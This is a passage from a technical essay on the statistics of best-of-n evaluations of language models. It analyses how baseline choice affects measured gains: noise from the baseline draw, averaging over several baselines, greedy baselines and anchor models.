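|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.1 | 15.2 | 35.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 16.6 | 21.3 | 36.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 17.4 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 11.9 | 12.9 | 20.2 | 0.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5 | 15.2 | 22.8 | 9.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 14.3 | 18.1 | 26.8 | 11.8 |

In 23 of the 24 combinations, the delta is at least 9 points, more than four times the ceiling. Redrawing the baselines would not plausibly turn these improvements into losses. For example, a shift of 2 points would leave the delta for Llama-3.1 8B with URM between 18.7 and 22.7 points.

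The exception is Qwen-2.5 72B with URM, at 0.7 points. A 2-point shift in the wrong direction would make it −1.3. If the expected delta were 0.7 and the standard deviation across baseline draws were 1.5 points, about one draw in three would give a negative result. Gupta and Srikumar call the gains for this pairing minimal and draw no conclusion from their sign, but the result should not be called robust. A high intraclass correlation would not make it so. With the same standard deviation, the six URM averages would have a correlation of about 0.95, close to the figure in *DERELAB*, because the other five models differ so much from this one.

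The top verifier's rank is also robust to the choice of baseline. The Gemma reward model leads by at least 7 points for all six models, and much of the baseline noise cancels in that lead because all four verifiers were compared against the same baseline answers.

A different baseline draw could more easily overturn claims that an improvement exceeds a threshold. Gupta and Srikumar write that with the Gemma reward model every model improves by over 20 points, and the two Llama models by over 35. On the open-ended prompts the relevant averages are 20.2, 35.9 and 36.7, so a different draw could easily have put one of them below its threshold. On m-ArenaHard the 20-point claim is false even with the baselines they drew, because the averages for Qwen-2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B are about 17 points.

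m-ArenaHard also tests their claim that selection by perplexity fails on programming and mathematics. The published deltas suggest about 250 prompts per language, or 1,750 in all, with a ceiling of 2.4 points. Perplexity under Gemma lowered the results of Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B by 19 and 17 points, far more than a redraw could explain. Perplexity under Llama lowered them by only 3 and 4 points, which a redraw might reverse. It also raised the result of Qwen-2.5 14B by almost 13 points, so perplexity did help in one case, and by too much to blame on a lucky baseline.

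### One language at a time

The pilot measured the stability of a nine-language average, and single languages are much less stable. If a new baseline draw moved the nine deltas by +7, −4, +2, −8, +5, +6, −3, −1 and +5 points, the average would move by only 1 point, although five of the languages moved by 5 or more. Increases and decreases partly cancel in the average. Whatever the pilot's figure of 2 points measured, the same measure for a single language would be about three times as large, or around 6 points.

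The ceiling is 6.3 points for languages with 250 prompts and 7.1 points for those with 200. The results for Qwen-2.5 72B with URM illustrate this.

| Language | Prompts | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 250 | +21.3 |
| Turkish | 250 | +10.7 |
| Punjabi | 200 | +8.5 |
| Hindi | 200 | +8.1 |
| Russian | 200 | −5.5 |
| Arabic | 250 | −5.6 |
| English | 250 | −7.6 |
| Chinese | 250 | −9.6 |
| Portuguese | 250 | −13.7 |

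Only Telugu and Portuguese are more than 1.96 ceiling standard deviations from zero. With nine languages, at least one such result would appear by chance more than a third of the time, so the Portuguese loss, which barely passes that threshold, is weak evidence. The Telugu result is much clearer. The nine deltas have a standard deviation of almost 12 points, and noise at the ceiling would account for fewer than 7. Some real differences between languages are therefore very likely, though we can't tell from most individual cells which languages they affect.

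Across all six models, 25 of the 54 single-language deltas with URM are too close to zero to establish their sign by this standard. The standard is strict for judging baseline noise alone, because the ceiling covers every source of noise, including the choice of prompts. But even with a baseline-draw standard deviation of 4.4 points, the lower estimate for 250 prompts, a measured delta of +5 could be negative with another draw.

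Comparisons between verifiers in one language have the same weakness. Gupta and Srikumar suggest that for the Qwen models, perplexity under Gemma works better in Hindi and perplexity under Llama works better in Arabic. Gemma leads in Hindi by 4.1 points for the 14B model and 3.1 for the 72B model, and Llama leads in Arabic by 7.4 and 4.8. If two verifiers selected answers of unrelated quality, redrawing their shared baseline would give the difference a standard deviation of 5.8 points in Hindi and 5.2 in Arabic. The real noise is probably smaller, since two perplexity scores will often select the same answer. The pattern appears in both Qwen models and may be real, but it needs more evidence than these four differences.

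Gupta and Srikumar are more careful in their limitations section than in their main text. They say that they used a single baseline because of their budget, that this may add variance, and that its effect across models and languages "remains uncertain". They also warn that the judge's preferences may affect the results, particularly in other languages and cultures.

They compared two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on the open-ended experiments that used Llama-based verifiers, and found that the judges' deltas were within 3 points of each other on average. Gemini was 25 times cheaper, so they used it for everything else. A 3-point difference is at least as large as the variation they found between baselines. If it reflects a difference in what the two judges prefer, sampling more baselines from the model would not remove it, and it would be enough to change the sign of the 0.7-point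 result for Qwen-2.5 72B.

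## Averaging over several baseline answers

Averaging over several baseline answers reduces the noise from the baseline draw without changing what the experiment measures. The model writes K ordinary answers to each prompt, the judge compares the selected answer with each of them, and the experimenter averages the K verdicts. If the selected letter to the landlord beats four of five baseline letters, that prompt contributes a win rate of 80%, or a delta of +60. A box plot over baselines uses the same verdicts but shows K separate deltas, one per baseline.

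The experimenter has to average the verdicts rather than take a majority vote. A letter with a 70% chance of beating an ordinary letter wins 70% of its comparisons on average, however many there are. But it wins a majority of five comparisons 84% of the time, so counting majorities would inflate its win rate.

### How much noise goes away

Let D be the variance of one verdict that comes from the baseline draw, and R the variance that comes from differences between prompts and their selected answers. Averaging over K baselines divides D by K and leaves R alone, so with m prompts

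$$\text{Var}(\text{result}) = \frac{1}{m}\left(R + \frac{D}{K}\right).$$

Adding baseline answers reduces judge noise as well as D, because the judge gives a new verdict on each one. Judging an old pair again reduces only the judge noise. If baseline answers are easy to produce, it is therefore better to use a judge call on a new one.

In the ideal case with n = 5, D is 0.119 and R is 0.020 for the win rate. The table compares four ways of running that experiment.

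| Design | Answers to write | Verdicts | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, 1 baseline each | 3,000 | 500 | 1.67 points |
| 500 prompts, 5 baselines each | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.93 points |
| 833 prompts, 1 baseline each | 5,000 | 833 | 1.29 points |
| 2,500 prompts, 1 baseline each | 15,000 | 2,500 | 0.75 points |

For a fixed number of verdicts, adding prompts is better than adding baselines, because a new prompt reduces R as well as D. But each new prompt also needs its own five candidates, so if the number of written answers is fixed instead, using five baselines for each of 500 prompts is better than using one for each of 833.

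With unlimited baselines, the standard error for 500 prompts would still be 0.63 points. Most of the possible gain comes early. When K equals D/R, the two parts of the variance are equal, and further averaging can cut the standard error by at most 29%. This happens at K = 6 in the ideal case. It happens at about 36 answers per task for the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where answer noise was far larger than question noise.

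According to the same paper, averaging can make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so it is too small to detect. With enough answers per question, it becomes statistically significant, though no more useful. Experimenters who average over many baselines should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

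### More baselines or more prompts

Let c_p be the cost of adding a prompt, including its candidate pool, and c_b the cost of writing and judging one baseline answer. A budget B pays for m = B / (c_p + K c_b) prompts. Putting this into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R + \frac{D}{K}\right)(c_p + K c_b) = \frac{1}{B}\left(R c_p + D c_b + K R c_b + \frac{D c_p}{K}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

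$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_b} \times \frac{D}{R}}.$$

Suppose writing an answer and judging a pair each use one unit of the budget, and running the verifier uses almost none. With n = 5, each prompt uses 5 units, plus 2 for each baseline. In the ideal case D/R is 6, so the best K is √(2.5 × 6), or about 4. A budget of 3,500 units gives these results.

| Baselines per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the win rate |
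|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.67 points |
| 2 | 389 | 1.43 points |
| 4 | 269 | 1.36 points |
| 10 | 140 | 1.51 points |

The minimum is flat. Three or five baselines would do almost as well as four, so a rough guess at D/R is good enough.

Real verifiers probably have a lower D/R than the ideal one. If the baseline draw contributes 50% to 70% of the total variance, D/R is between 1 and 2.3, and the best K for n = 5 is about 2. The best K is higher for large pools because each prompt costs more. With n = 100 and the same unit costs, the best K is between 7 and 11, and the standard error would be a fifth to a third lower than with one baseline on the same budget.

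Gupta and Srikumar, who went up to n = 100, thought that using several baselines throughout would take too many resources. Generating four more baselines adds only 4% to a pool of 100 answers. Judging them takes more resources, because each one must be compared with every selected answer. With four verifiers, that means 16 more verdicts per prompt at each value of n. Gupta and Srikumar could have limited the extra baselines to n = 100, the value for which they published results by language. If the baseline draw contributed 70% of the variance, five baselines would have lowered the standard error for a language with 250 prompts from 6.3 to about 4.2 points. The standard error for the nine-language average would still have been about twice their 0.7-point result, too large to determine its sign.

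The same trade-off arises with human raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating on each of n documents with studies that collected two ratings on each of n/2 documents. The single-rated studies gave consistently more stable rankings, as the formula predicts. When the budget counts only ratings, new documents add nothing to it, so c_p is zero and there is never a reason to rate a document more than once.

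*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items. The choice of metric probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), some metrics that depend on how ratings are spread within an item reached significance with 1,000 ratings in total, but needed 40 to 100 of them on each item. Switching the resampling scheme also raised the required total from 500 ratings to 2,500 for accuracy and three other metrics. A delta is a plain average of verdicts, so the formula applies to it, but the argument for very large K doesn't.

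The formula requires D and R, which can't be estimated separately from one baseline per prompt. Drawing a second baseline for some of the prompts is enough. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for coding tests in which 1,100 outputs cover 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. In a best-of-n test with 500 prompts, one could draw a second baseline for a random 125. Without ties, D for the delta is twice the rate at which the verdicts from the two baselines disagree. If they disagree on 35% of the 125 prompts, D is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.09. For a delta of 15 points, the total variance is 0.98, so R is 0.28. These values suggest using two or three baselines per prompt at n = 5.

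Cheng and colleagues also use the repeats to narrow the confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. That gain would not carry over fully to best-of-n. Their intervals are for the average over a fixed list of tasks and planned runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They are also narrowest when repeated runs agree, but averaging over baselines is most useful when the verdicts disagree.

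### Baselines from the candidate pool

The candidate pool already contains n answers from the same model. Using them as baselines would avoid generating new ones, but it changes the expected delta. The results below are for the ideal case, where the judge agrees with the verifier.

| n | Fresh answer | Random member of the pool | Random rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +33 | +50 | +100 |
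| 5 | +67 | +80 | +100 |
| 100 | +98 | +99 | +100 |

A fresh letter sometimes beats all the candidates, but a letter from the pool can never beat the selected one. At n = 5, a random member of the pool therefore gives +80, the same as a baseline that copies a candidate's random seed. A random rejected candidate always loses, so the last column is +100 at every n, and an experimenter who used rejected candidates would find no benefit from a larger pool.

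The bias is smaller for a realistic verifier but doesn't disappear. The verifier ranked the rejected candidates lower, so on average they are worse than the model's ordinary answers. If the verifier's scores are only weakly related to the judge's preferences, comparing with rejected candidates multiplies a small delta by about n/(n − 1). At n = 5, an expected delta of 20 would be measured as 25. A random member of the pool would give nearly the right delta in this case, since on average it is as good as an ordinary answer.

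Removing the comparisons of an answer with itself makes the best-of-n estimate worse. Only the rejected candidates remain as baselines, so the ideal delta at n = 5 rises from +80 to +100, when it should be +67. The same correction is right in other settings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* applies it when using one set of stored answers to estimate how much two runs of the same model differ, and it works there because neither answer has been selected.

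### Splitting a larger pool

Stored answers make valid baselines if the verifier could not have selected them. Suppose the model has written ten letters to the landlord. The experimenter picks five at random as candidates, has the verifier select the best one, and uses the other five as baselines. This gives the same expected delta as fresh baselines. Because the split was arbitrary, the experimenter can repeat the comparison with other splits and average the results.

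Ten letters allow 252 such splits, and a formula gives their average directly. Number the M stored answers by the verifier's ranking, with 1 as the best, and let v_jk be +1 if the judge prefers answer j to answer k, −1 if it prefers k, and 0 for a tie. The average delta over all splits is

$$\frac{1}{(M-n)\binom{M}{n}}\sum_{j<k}\left[\binom{M-j-1}{n-1}-\binom{M-k}{n-1}\right]v_{jk}.$$

The first term in the bracket counts the pools in which j is the selected answer and k is left over as a baseline. The second counts the pools in which k is selected and j is left over, which reverses the sign of the verdict. If the judge always agrees with the verifier, every v_jk is +1. For M = 10 and n = 5, the formula then gives 840/1,260, or +67 points, as expected.

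For two letters next to each other in the ranking, the two terms cancel. Pairs near the bottom of the ranking also have no weight, because neither letter can be the best of five. That leaves 30 of the 45 pairs, so one verdict on each covers all 252 splits for a prompt, as long as the judge's verdict does not depend on the order of the two letters. An experimenter who cannot collect 30 verdicts per prompt can use a few random splits, which take five verdicts each.

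The 252 splits share the same ten letters, so they are not independent experiments. *Holdout Best-of-N* makes this point about splits of a verifier's scores and recommends calculating one number per prompt, then taking the standard error from the spread of those numbers across prompts. Treating every split as a separate observation would make the standard error much too small.

A pool of 100 answers leaves none to serve as baselines at n = 100. For a curve from 5 to 100 candidates, the simplest approach is to store 105 answers and set aside the same five as baselines at every n. Using the same baselines for all points on the curve keeps the differences between them precise.

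### Scoring each answer once

The number of verdicts grows quickly when several selected answers are each compared with several baselines. With four verifiers and five baselines, the judge must give 20 verdicts per prompt. If the judge scores each answer separately instead, nine scores are enough, because the experimenter can compare any two scores without asking the judge again. For the ten stored letters, ten scores would replace 30 verdicts. Separate scoring doesn't reduce the judge's work when there is one selected answer and five baselines, since it takes six scores instead of five verdicts.

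The disadvantage is again that many scores are equal. In the main benchmark of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairwise comparisons between similar candidates tied. The reference labels for the same answers tied in only 16% of pairs. If ties fall at random, detecting a modest difference at a 67% tie rate takes about three times as many comparisons as with no ties.

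Averaging over several baselines does not remove the error in the selected letter's own score. The experimenter scores that letter once and uses the score in all K comparisons, so if it is too low, it is too low in every one of them. In direct comparisons, the judge reads the selected letter again each time, so the judge's random errors tend to average out. Scoring the selected letter several times and using the mean would reduce both the error and the number of ties.

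Another option is to replace the win rate with the average score of the selected answers minus the average score of ordinary ones. The candidate pool can then serve as its own baseline. Every candidate is an ordinary answer before selection, so the pool's average score is an unbiased estimate of what one ordinary answer would get. Schweisthal and colleagues measure the gain from best-of-n this way, subtracting the estimated value at n = 1 from the estimated value at n and using the same stored pool for both. Sharing the pool doesn't bias the result because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Win rates lack that property, so using pool members as baselines biases them.

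The experimenter still has to keep the scores used for selection out of the evaluation. When the same noisy scorer both selects and evaluates, *Holdout Best-of-N* shows that scoring the winner again and using only the new score for evaluation removes the bias. With five candidates, this takes six scoring calls instead of five.

### Resampling a stored baseline

Several works from 2025 and 2026 estimate how much a baseline varies by resampling stored results or by running the baseline many times. Their methods sound alike but measure different things, because they redraw different units, from single answers to whole runs and prompts.

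The closest to a new baseline draw is *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). It compares ShinkaEvolve, a system that improves programs over many generations, with plain random sampling of programs from a model. From 2,000 stored programs, it calculates the chance that a random k of them would include at least one that matches ShinkaEvolve's score. If c of the stored programs do, the chance is

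$$1 - \binom{2000-c}{k}\Big/\binom{2000}{k}.$$

With c = 2 and k = 500, for example, this is 44%. The calculation redraws the baseline's programs but keeps ShinkaEvolve's score fixed. The result also depends on how lucky the 2,000 programs were. Two successes in 2,000 are compatible with true success rates that would give anything from about 6% to 84%.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026; not the Gupta of the multilingual study) resampled whole runs in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline is "Sequential Best-of-N", in which a model writes several modifications of a program, keeps the best program found so far and repeats. For each problem, they stored the final scores of 100 baseline runs with the smaller models and 30 with the larger ones. To test another search method, they ran it five times and compared its best score with the best of five stored baseline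 scores drawn with replacement, repeating the draw 100,000 times.

Drawing 100,000 resamples from 30 runs adds no information beyond what those runs contain. The best of the 30 appears in 16% of the resamples, so a method reaches p < 0.05 only by beating all 30 runs. If scores rarely tie, a method that is no better than the baseline will do that with probability 5/35, or 14%. The actual false-positive rate is therefore nearly three times the nominal 5%. With 100 stored runs, it is still about 9%. Gupta and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory. For their conclusions across all the problems, they use a permutation test, which does not have this flaw.

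Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, redraw both sides of the comparison. Their method gives some prompts more candidates than others, and their baseline is ordinary best-of-n with the same total number of candidates. They compare the two on 50 batches of five prompts and estimate each batch's win rate from 100 runs. Their box plots show the spread across the 50 batches, which reflects differences between groups of prompts, not between baseline draws.

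A win rate estimated from 100 runs is still noisy. If the runs are independent, a win rate of 58% has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and a box plot of 50 such estimates would have a box about 6.7 points high even if every batch had the same true win rate. The 12 boxes that Raman and colleagues report for their main experiment are 5.8 points high on average. The batches may therefore hardly differ in true win rate, and the best win rates of around 70% could be luck. This noise adds a standard error of less than one point to the average over all 50 batches, so it doesn't undermine their main finding that uneven allocation beats even allocation.

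Schweisthal and colleagues use a bootstrap that multiplies each prompt's estimated gain by a random weight and recalculates the average, without redrawing answers or runs. Like any error bar over prompts, the resulting error bar also covers the randomness of the answers.

The same approach works for a delta averaged over K baselines. The experimenter calculates one average verdict per prompt and resamples the prompts. Also resampling the K verdicts within each prompt would count part of the baseline noise twice. In the ideal case with n = 5, 500 prompts and five baselines, this would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 0.9.

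## Greedy answers and other models as baselines

Averaging over several randomly drawn baselines makes the win rate depend less on the draw. An experimenter can also compare every selected answer with a text that stays the same from run to run. There are three common ways to do this, and each measures something different.

| Baseline | What the delta measures | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|
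| Random answer with a fixed seed | Gain over an ordinary answer | A different seed |
| Greedy answer | Gain over the model's most predictable answer | In principle, nothing |
| Stored answers from an anchor model | Standing against another model | A new set of answers from the anchor, or a different anchor |

### A fixed seed keeps one draw

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. With the same seed, prompt and software, the model should write the same sixth letter to the landlord every time, and anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same delta.

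The delta is still the result of one draw. Suppose the expected delta is +15, the test has 250 prompts, and the delta has a standard deviation of 5.2 points when the baselines are redrawn. One seed might give +9 and another +19. Ten reruns with the first seed would all give +9, so they would not reveal the 6-point error.

Fixing the seed lets others check the calculation and gives several verifiers the same baseline answers. But an experimenter could try five seeds and report the best result, which would overstate the delta by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 6 points here. To prevent this, the experimenter should choose the seed before seeing any results.

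### Greedy answers make the result repeatable, not more precise

A greedy answer depends only on the model and the prompt, apart from small hardware effects that can change outputs even at temperature zero. It is not drawn at random, so the baseline-draw variance is zero.

However, the error bar over prompts hardly changes, because the total variance of a verdict depends only on the overall win and loss rates. Drawing the baseline at random contributes much of that variance. A greedy baseline removes the random draw, but the same kind of variation then appears between prompts, because the greedy letter happens to be strong on some prompts and weak on others.

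Khairi and colleagues used greedy baselines to test two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya Expanse and Qwen3, with GPT-4o as the judge. The tests covered English, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. The deltas for single languages are multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 prompts per language. Their standard errors are between 5.4 and 6.1 points, and the maximum possible with 250 prompts is 6.3 points, whatever the baseline.

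Each prompt also has only one greedy answer, so an experimenter can't reduce the error by averaging over several. If the baseline draw contributed 70% of the variance, a greedy baseline would require more than twice as many prompts to match the precision of five random baselines per prompt.

### Greedy answers are usually better than average

Khairi and colleagues used greedy baselines because they wanted to compare against the strongest single answer. They sampled five answers per prompt at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0 and scored them, using a reward model for the open-ended prompts. At every temperature, the greedy answer scored at least as well as the average sample. A gain over greedy answers therefore tends to be smaller than a gain over randomly sampled ones.

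Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* when they compared greedy answers with the average of 16 sampled runs at temperature 1 for seven models. On Arena-Hard, greedy answers did better for six of the seven, by up to 7.6 points of win rate against a fixed opponent. On AlpacaEval 2, sampled answers did better for six of the seven, though for most models the gap was at most about one standard deviation between runs. Half of the AlpacaEval prompts ask for information, while more than half of the Arena-Hard prompts involve code. On the creative tasks of a third benchmark, WildBench, greedy and sampled answers scored almost the same for two of three models. A greedy baseline may therefore be no harder to beat than a random one for a task like writing a letter to a landlord.

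Song and colleagues also ran best-of-n on Llama-3 8B with two reward models as verifiers. Their results show how much the choice between the two baselines can matter. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by win rate against an outside model. Each range spans the results for the two verifiers.

| Test | Greedy | Average sample | Best-of-n | Gain over greedy | Gain over average sample |
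|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 60.4–62.2 | 2–4 | 29–30 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.4 | 84.2–85.7 | 17–18 | 20–21 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.1–63.9 | 15–16 | 12–13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 30.0–31.2 | 3–4 | 1–2 |

On HumanEval, best-of-n nearly doubled the accuracy of a random sample. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) improved accuracy almost as much without extra compute. Reporting only the 30-point gain over random samples at temperature 1 would be correct, but it would mislead readers who could switch to greedy decoding.

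The advantage of greedy answers also differs between models. On Arena-Hard, it was 7.6 points for Qwen2 7B and zero for Mistral 7B. If selection improved both models equally over their ordinary answers, it would look much less useful for Qwen2 than for Mistral in a study with greedy baselines.

A better baseline can raise the delta. Suppose the greedy letter beats a share g of the model's ordinary letters on every prompt, and the judge agrees with the verifier. The best of n ordinary letters then beats the greedy letter with probability 1 − gⁿ. With g = 0.6 and n = 5, it wins 92% of the time against the greedy letter and 83% against a random letter. The best of n loses to a random letter mostly when that letter is one of the best the model can write, and the greedy letter, which always beats 60% of letters in this example, is never that good.

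Real verifiers behave as if the pool were much smaller. At an effective n of 1.5, the win rate is 60% against a random letter and 53.5% against the greedy letter, so the delta falls from +20 to +7. A modest advantage for greedy answers can therefore remove most of the measured gain for verifiers of this quality.

### When the greedy answer is also a candidate

In most of their experiments, Khairi and colleagues put the greedy answer in the candidate pool with four random samples. They call this "hedged" sampling, because the verifier can fall back on the greedy answer when the random ones are poor. One of their verifiers, the large language model Command A, compared the candidates with each other and chose the greedy answer on about 35% of prompts. Choosing at random would have picked it on 20%.

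This makes the pool and the baseline overlap. The overlap is part of the method here, since a user of hedged sampling would also sometimes receive the greedy answer, but it would be an error if the baseline were supposed to be a fresh random answer. Because of the overlap, a delta of +8 over all prompts means about +12 on the 65% where selection changed the answer, if the judge ties whenever the two texts are identical.

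The published standard errors suggest that the judge did not always call identical answers a tie. With 250 prompts, they imply that about 16% of comparisons were ties when the pool contained the greedy answer, and 1% or 2% when it didn't. If every identical pair had been a tie, the first figure would have been at least 35%. Either GPT-4o often picked a winner between two copies of the same text, or the greedy answer in the pool differed slightly from the one in the baseline. Both would add noise, but neither would favour the selected answer if the order of the two texts was balanced.

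Hedging raised the average delta in the six languages other than English by about 2 points. Each of the two averages covers 3,000 comparisons and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Gains over a greedy answer and gains against Gemini

The main results of Khairi and colleagues are gains of 17.3 points for Aya and 9.4 for Qwen over a single greedy answer, and an average gain of 6.8 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger and stronger model. All three figures are for languages other than English. The figures are not on the same scale, so the smaller gain against Gemini does not show that selection helped less against a strong opponent.

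The gains over the greedy answer are deltas from comparing the selected answer directly with the greedy one. For the gain against Gemini, GPT-4o separately compared the model's greedy answer and its selected answer with the same greedy answer from Gemini. The gain is the win rate of the selected answer minus that of the model's greedy answer.

The +17.3 also comes from a different verifier, which wrote a checklist for each prompt and then picked one of the five candidates. All the results in the table come from a single verifier that compares candidates with each other and with extra answers in another language.

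| | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Delta of the selected answer over the greedy answer | +15.7 | +9.4 |
| Win rate of the greedy answer against Gemini | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Win rate of the selected answer against Gemini | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| Change in win rate against Gemini | +7.3 | +6.3 |

Without ties, a one-point change in win rate changes delta by two points. The gains against Gemini would then be +14.7 and +12.7, close to the direct gain for Aya and larger than the direct gain for Qwen. Most of the apparent drop from 17.3 to 6.8 therefore arises because the two figures use different units and describe different verifiers.

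Even in the same units, the two kinds of gain can differ, because the gain against an outside opponent depends on how strong that opponent is. In the next table, the judge agrees with the verifier, n is 5, and the opponent's letter always falls at the same point in the model's range of quality.

| Share of the model's letters that the opponent's letter beats | Win rate of an ordinary letter | Win rate of the best of five | Gain |
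|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 47 points |
| 75% | 25% | 76% | 51 points |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 31 points |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Selection works equally well in every row, but it raises the win rate only slightly when the opponent is very weak, because the ordinary letter already wins, or very strong, because even the best letter loses.

Small gains against an outside model are also hard to measure in one language. In English, the same verifier raised Qwen's win rate against Gemini by 0.4 points, or one prompt out of 250, while its delta over Qwen's own greedy answers was +8.8. If selection changed the outcome against Gemini on 30% of prompts, the 0.4 would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the two results are compatible.

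### Choosing an anchor model

Gemini served as an anchor model in that comparison. Using one anchor for every system, as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do, avoids having to compare every pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the anchor. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons. They could then rank the models using each of the 22 as the anchor and compare each ranking with the one from all pairs.

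They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs, about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma and 21 with o3. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, did almost as badly as o3. Ranking quality forms an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's rank.

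Strong and weak anchors do badly because every system gets the same verdict against them on too many prompts. The o3 model beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the others. Averaged over pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share. If the judge only names a winner and ranks answers consistently, an anchor that beats a fraction a of the systems gives different verdicts on about 2a(1 − a) of the pairs, which is at most half. The share for o3 Mini could reach 61% because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones.

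The share of informative prompts determines how many prompts a test needs. The next table shows how many Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate are needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two systems.

| Informative prompts that favour the better system | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
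|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0 is too small to detect a 55–45 split reliably, even with the best anchor. At an average share of informative prompts, a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts instead of 1,143, but that is still more than the benchmark's 750.

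The choice of anchor affected the correlation with a human ranking about as much as the choice of judge. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.18, and the gap between the best and worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. A small pilot can prevent the worst choices of anchor. With only ten prompts and at least three models, estimates of each anchor's informativeness correlated above 0.86 with the values from the full test.

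Using several anchors helps too. In an appendix, Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time in random order and averaged the results over 40 orders. One random anchor gave an average τ of 0.92, and adding more raised it towards 1, which it must reach with all 22 because that is the full comparison. But researchers often pick the strongest model as the anchor, and o3 alone gave only 0.82. Each extra anchor requires another full set of verdicts, whereas replacing the strongest model with a mid-ranking one adds none.

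### Which model, and which of its answers

Switching from one anchor to another changes both the anchor's level of ability and the set of stored answers, which is one draw from what the new anchor could have written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one answer per model and prompt, so their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Repeated runs by Song and colleagues indicate the size of the second effect. They redrew each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts 16 times and compared them with the same stored answers from the benchmark's anchor. The win rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Because a comparison between two models is symmetric, the same figures would describe the noise from redrawing the anchor's answers if the two models swapped roles.

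Changing the baseline model can affect a win rate far more. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o and 72% of those with Claude 3 Opus.

Adding prompts reduces the noise from the draw, but it may not reduce the disadvantage of a badly chosen anchor. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, rankings based on the average anchor agreed with the human ranking nearly as well as the full comparison did once there were about 600 prompts. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far lower even with all 750.

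A box plot over several draws from one model, like Gupta and Srikumar's, shows only how much the delta varies with the draw. A narrow box is not evidence that the delta would be similar against greedy answers or another model.

### When a judge's preferences go in circles

Ranking systems by their results against an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A beats B. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval. They found circular preferences on single prompts, but these did not appear in the overall win rates when they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over both orders of the answers.

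They did find a milder inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores, gives every system a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, so the two have equal strength and should have the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. With 805 prompts, this 4-point gap would have a standard error of up to 2.7 points if the three win rates were independent, so this one example could be chance.

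The effect on rankings was more noticeable. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. On average, 61% kept their rank when one baseline was replaced with another. These results are still compatible with the high correlations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues report. If four pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places, eight of the 20 models change rank, but only four of the 190 pairs of models change order.

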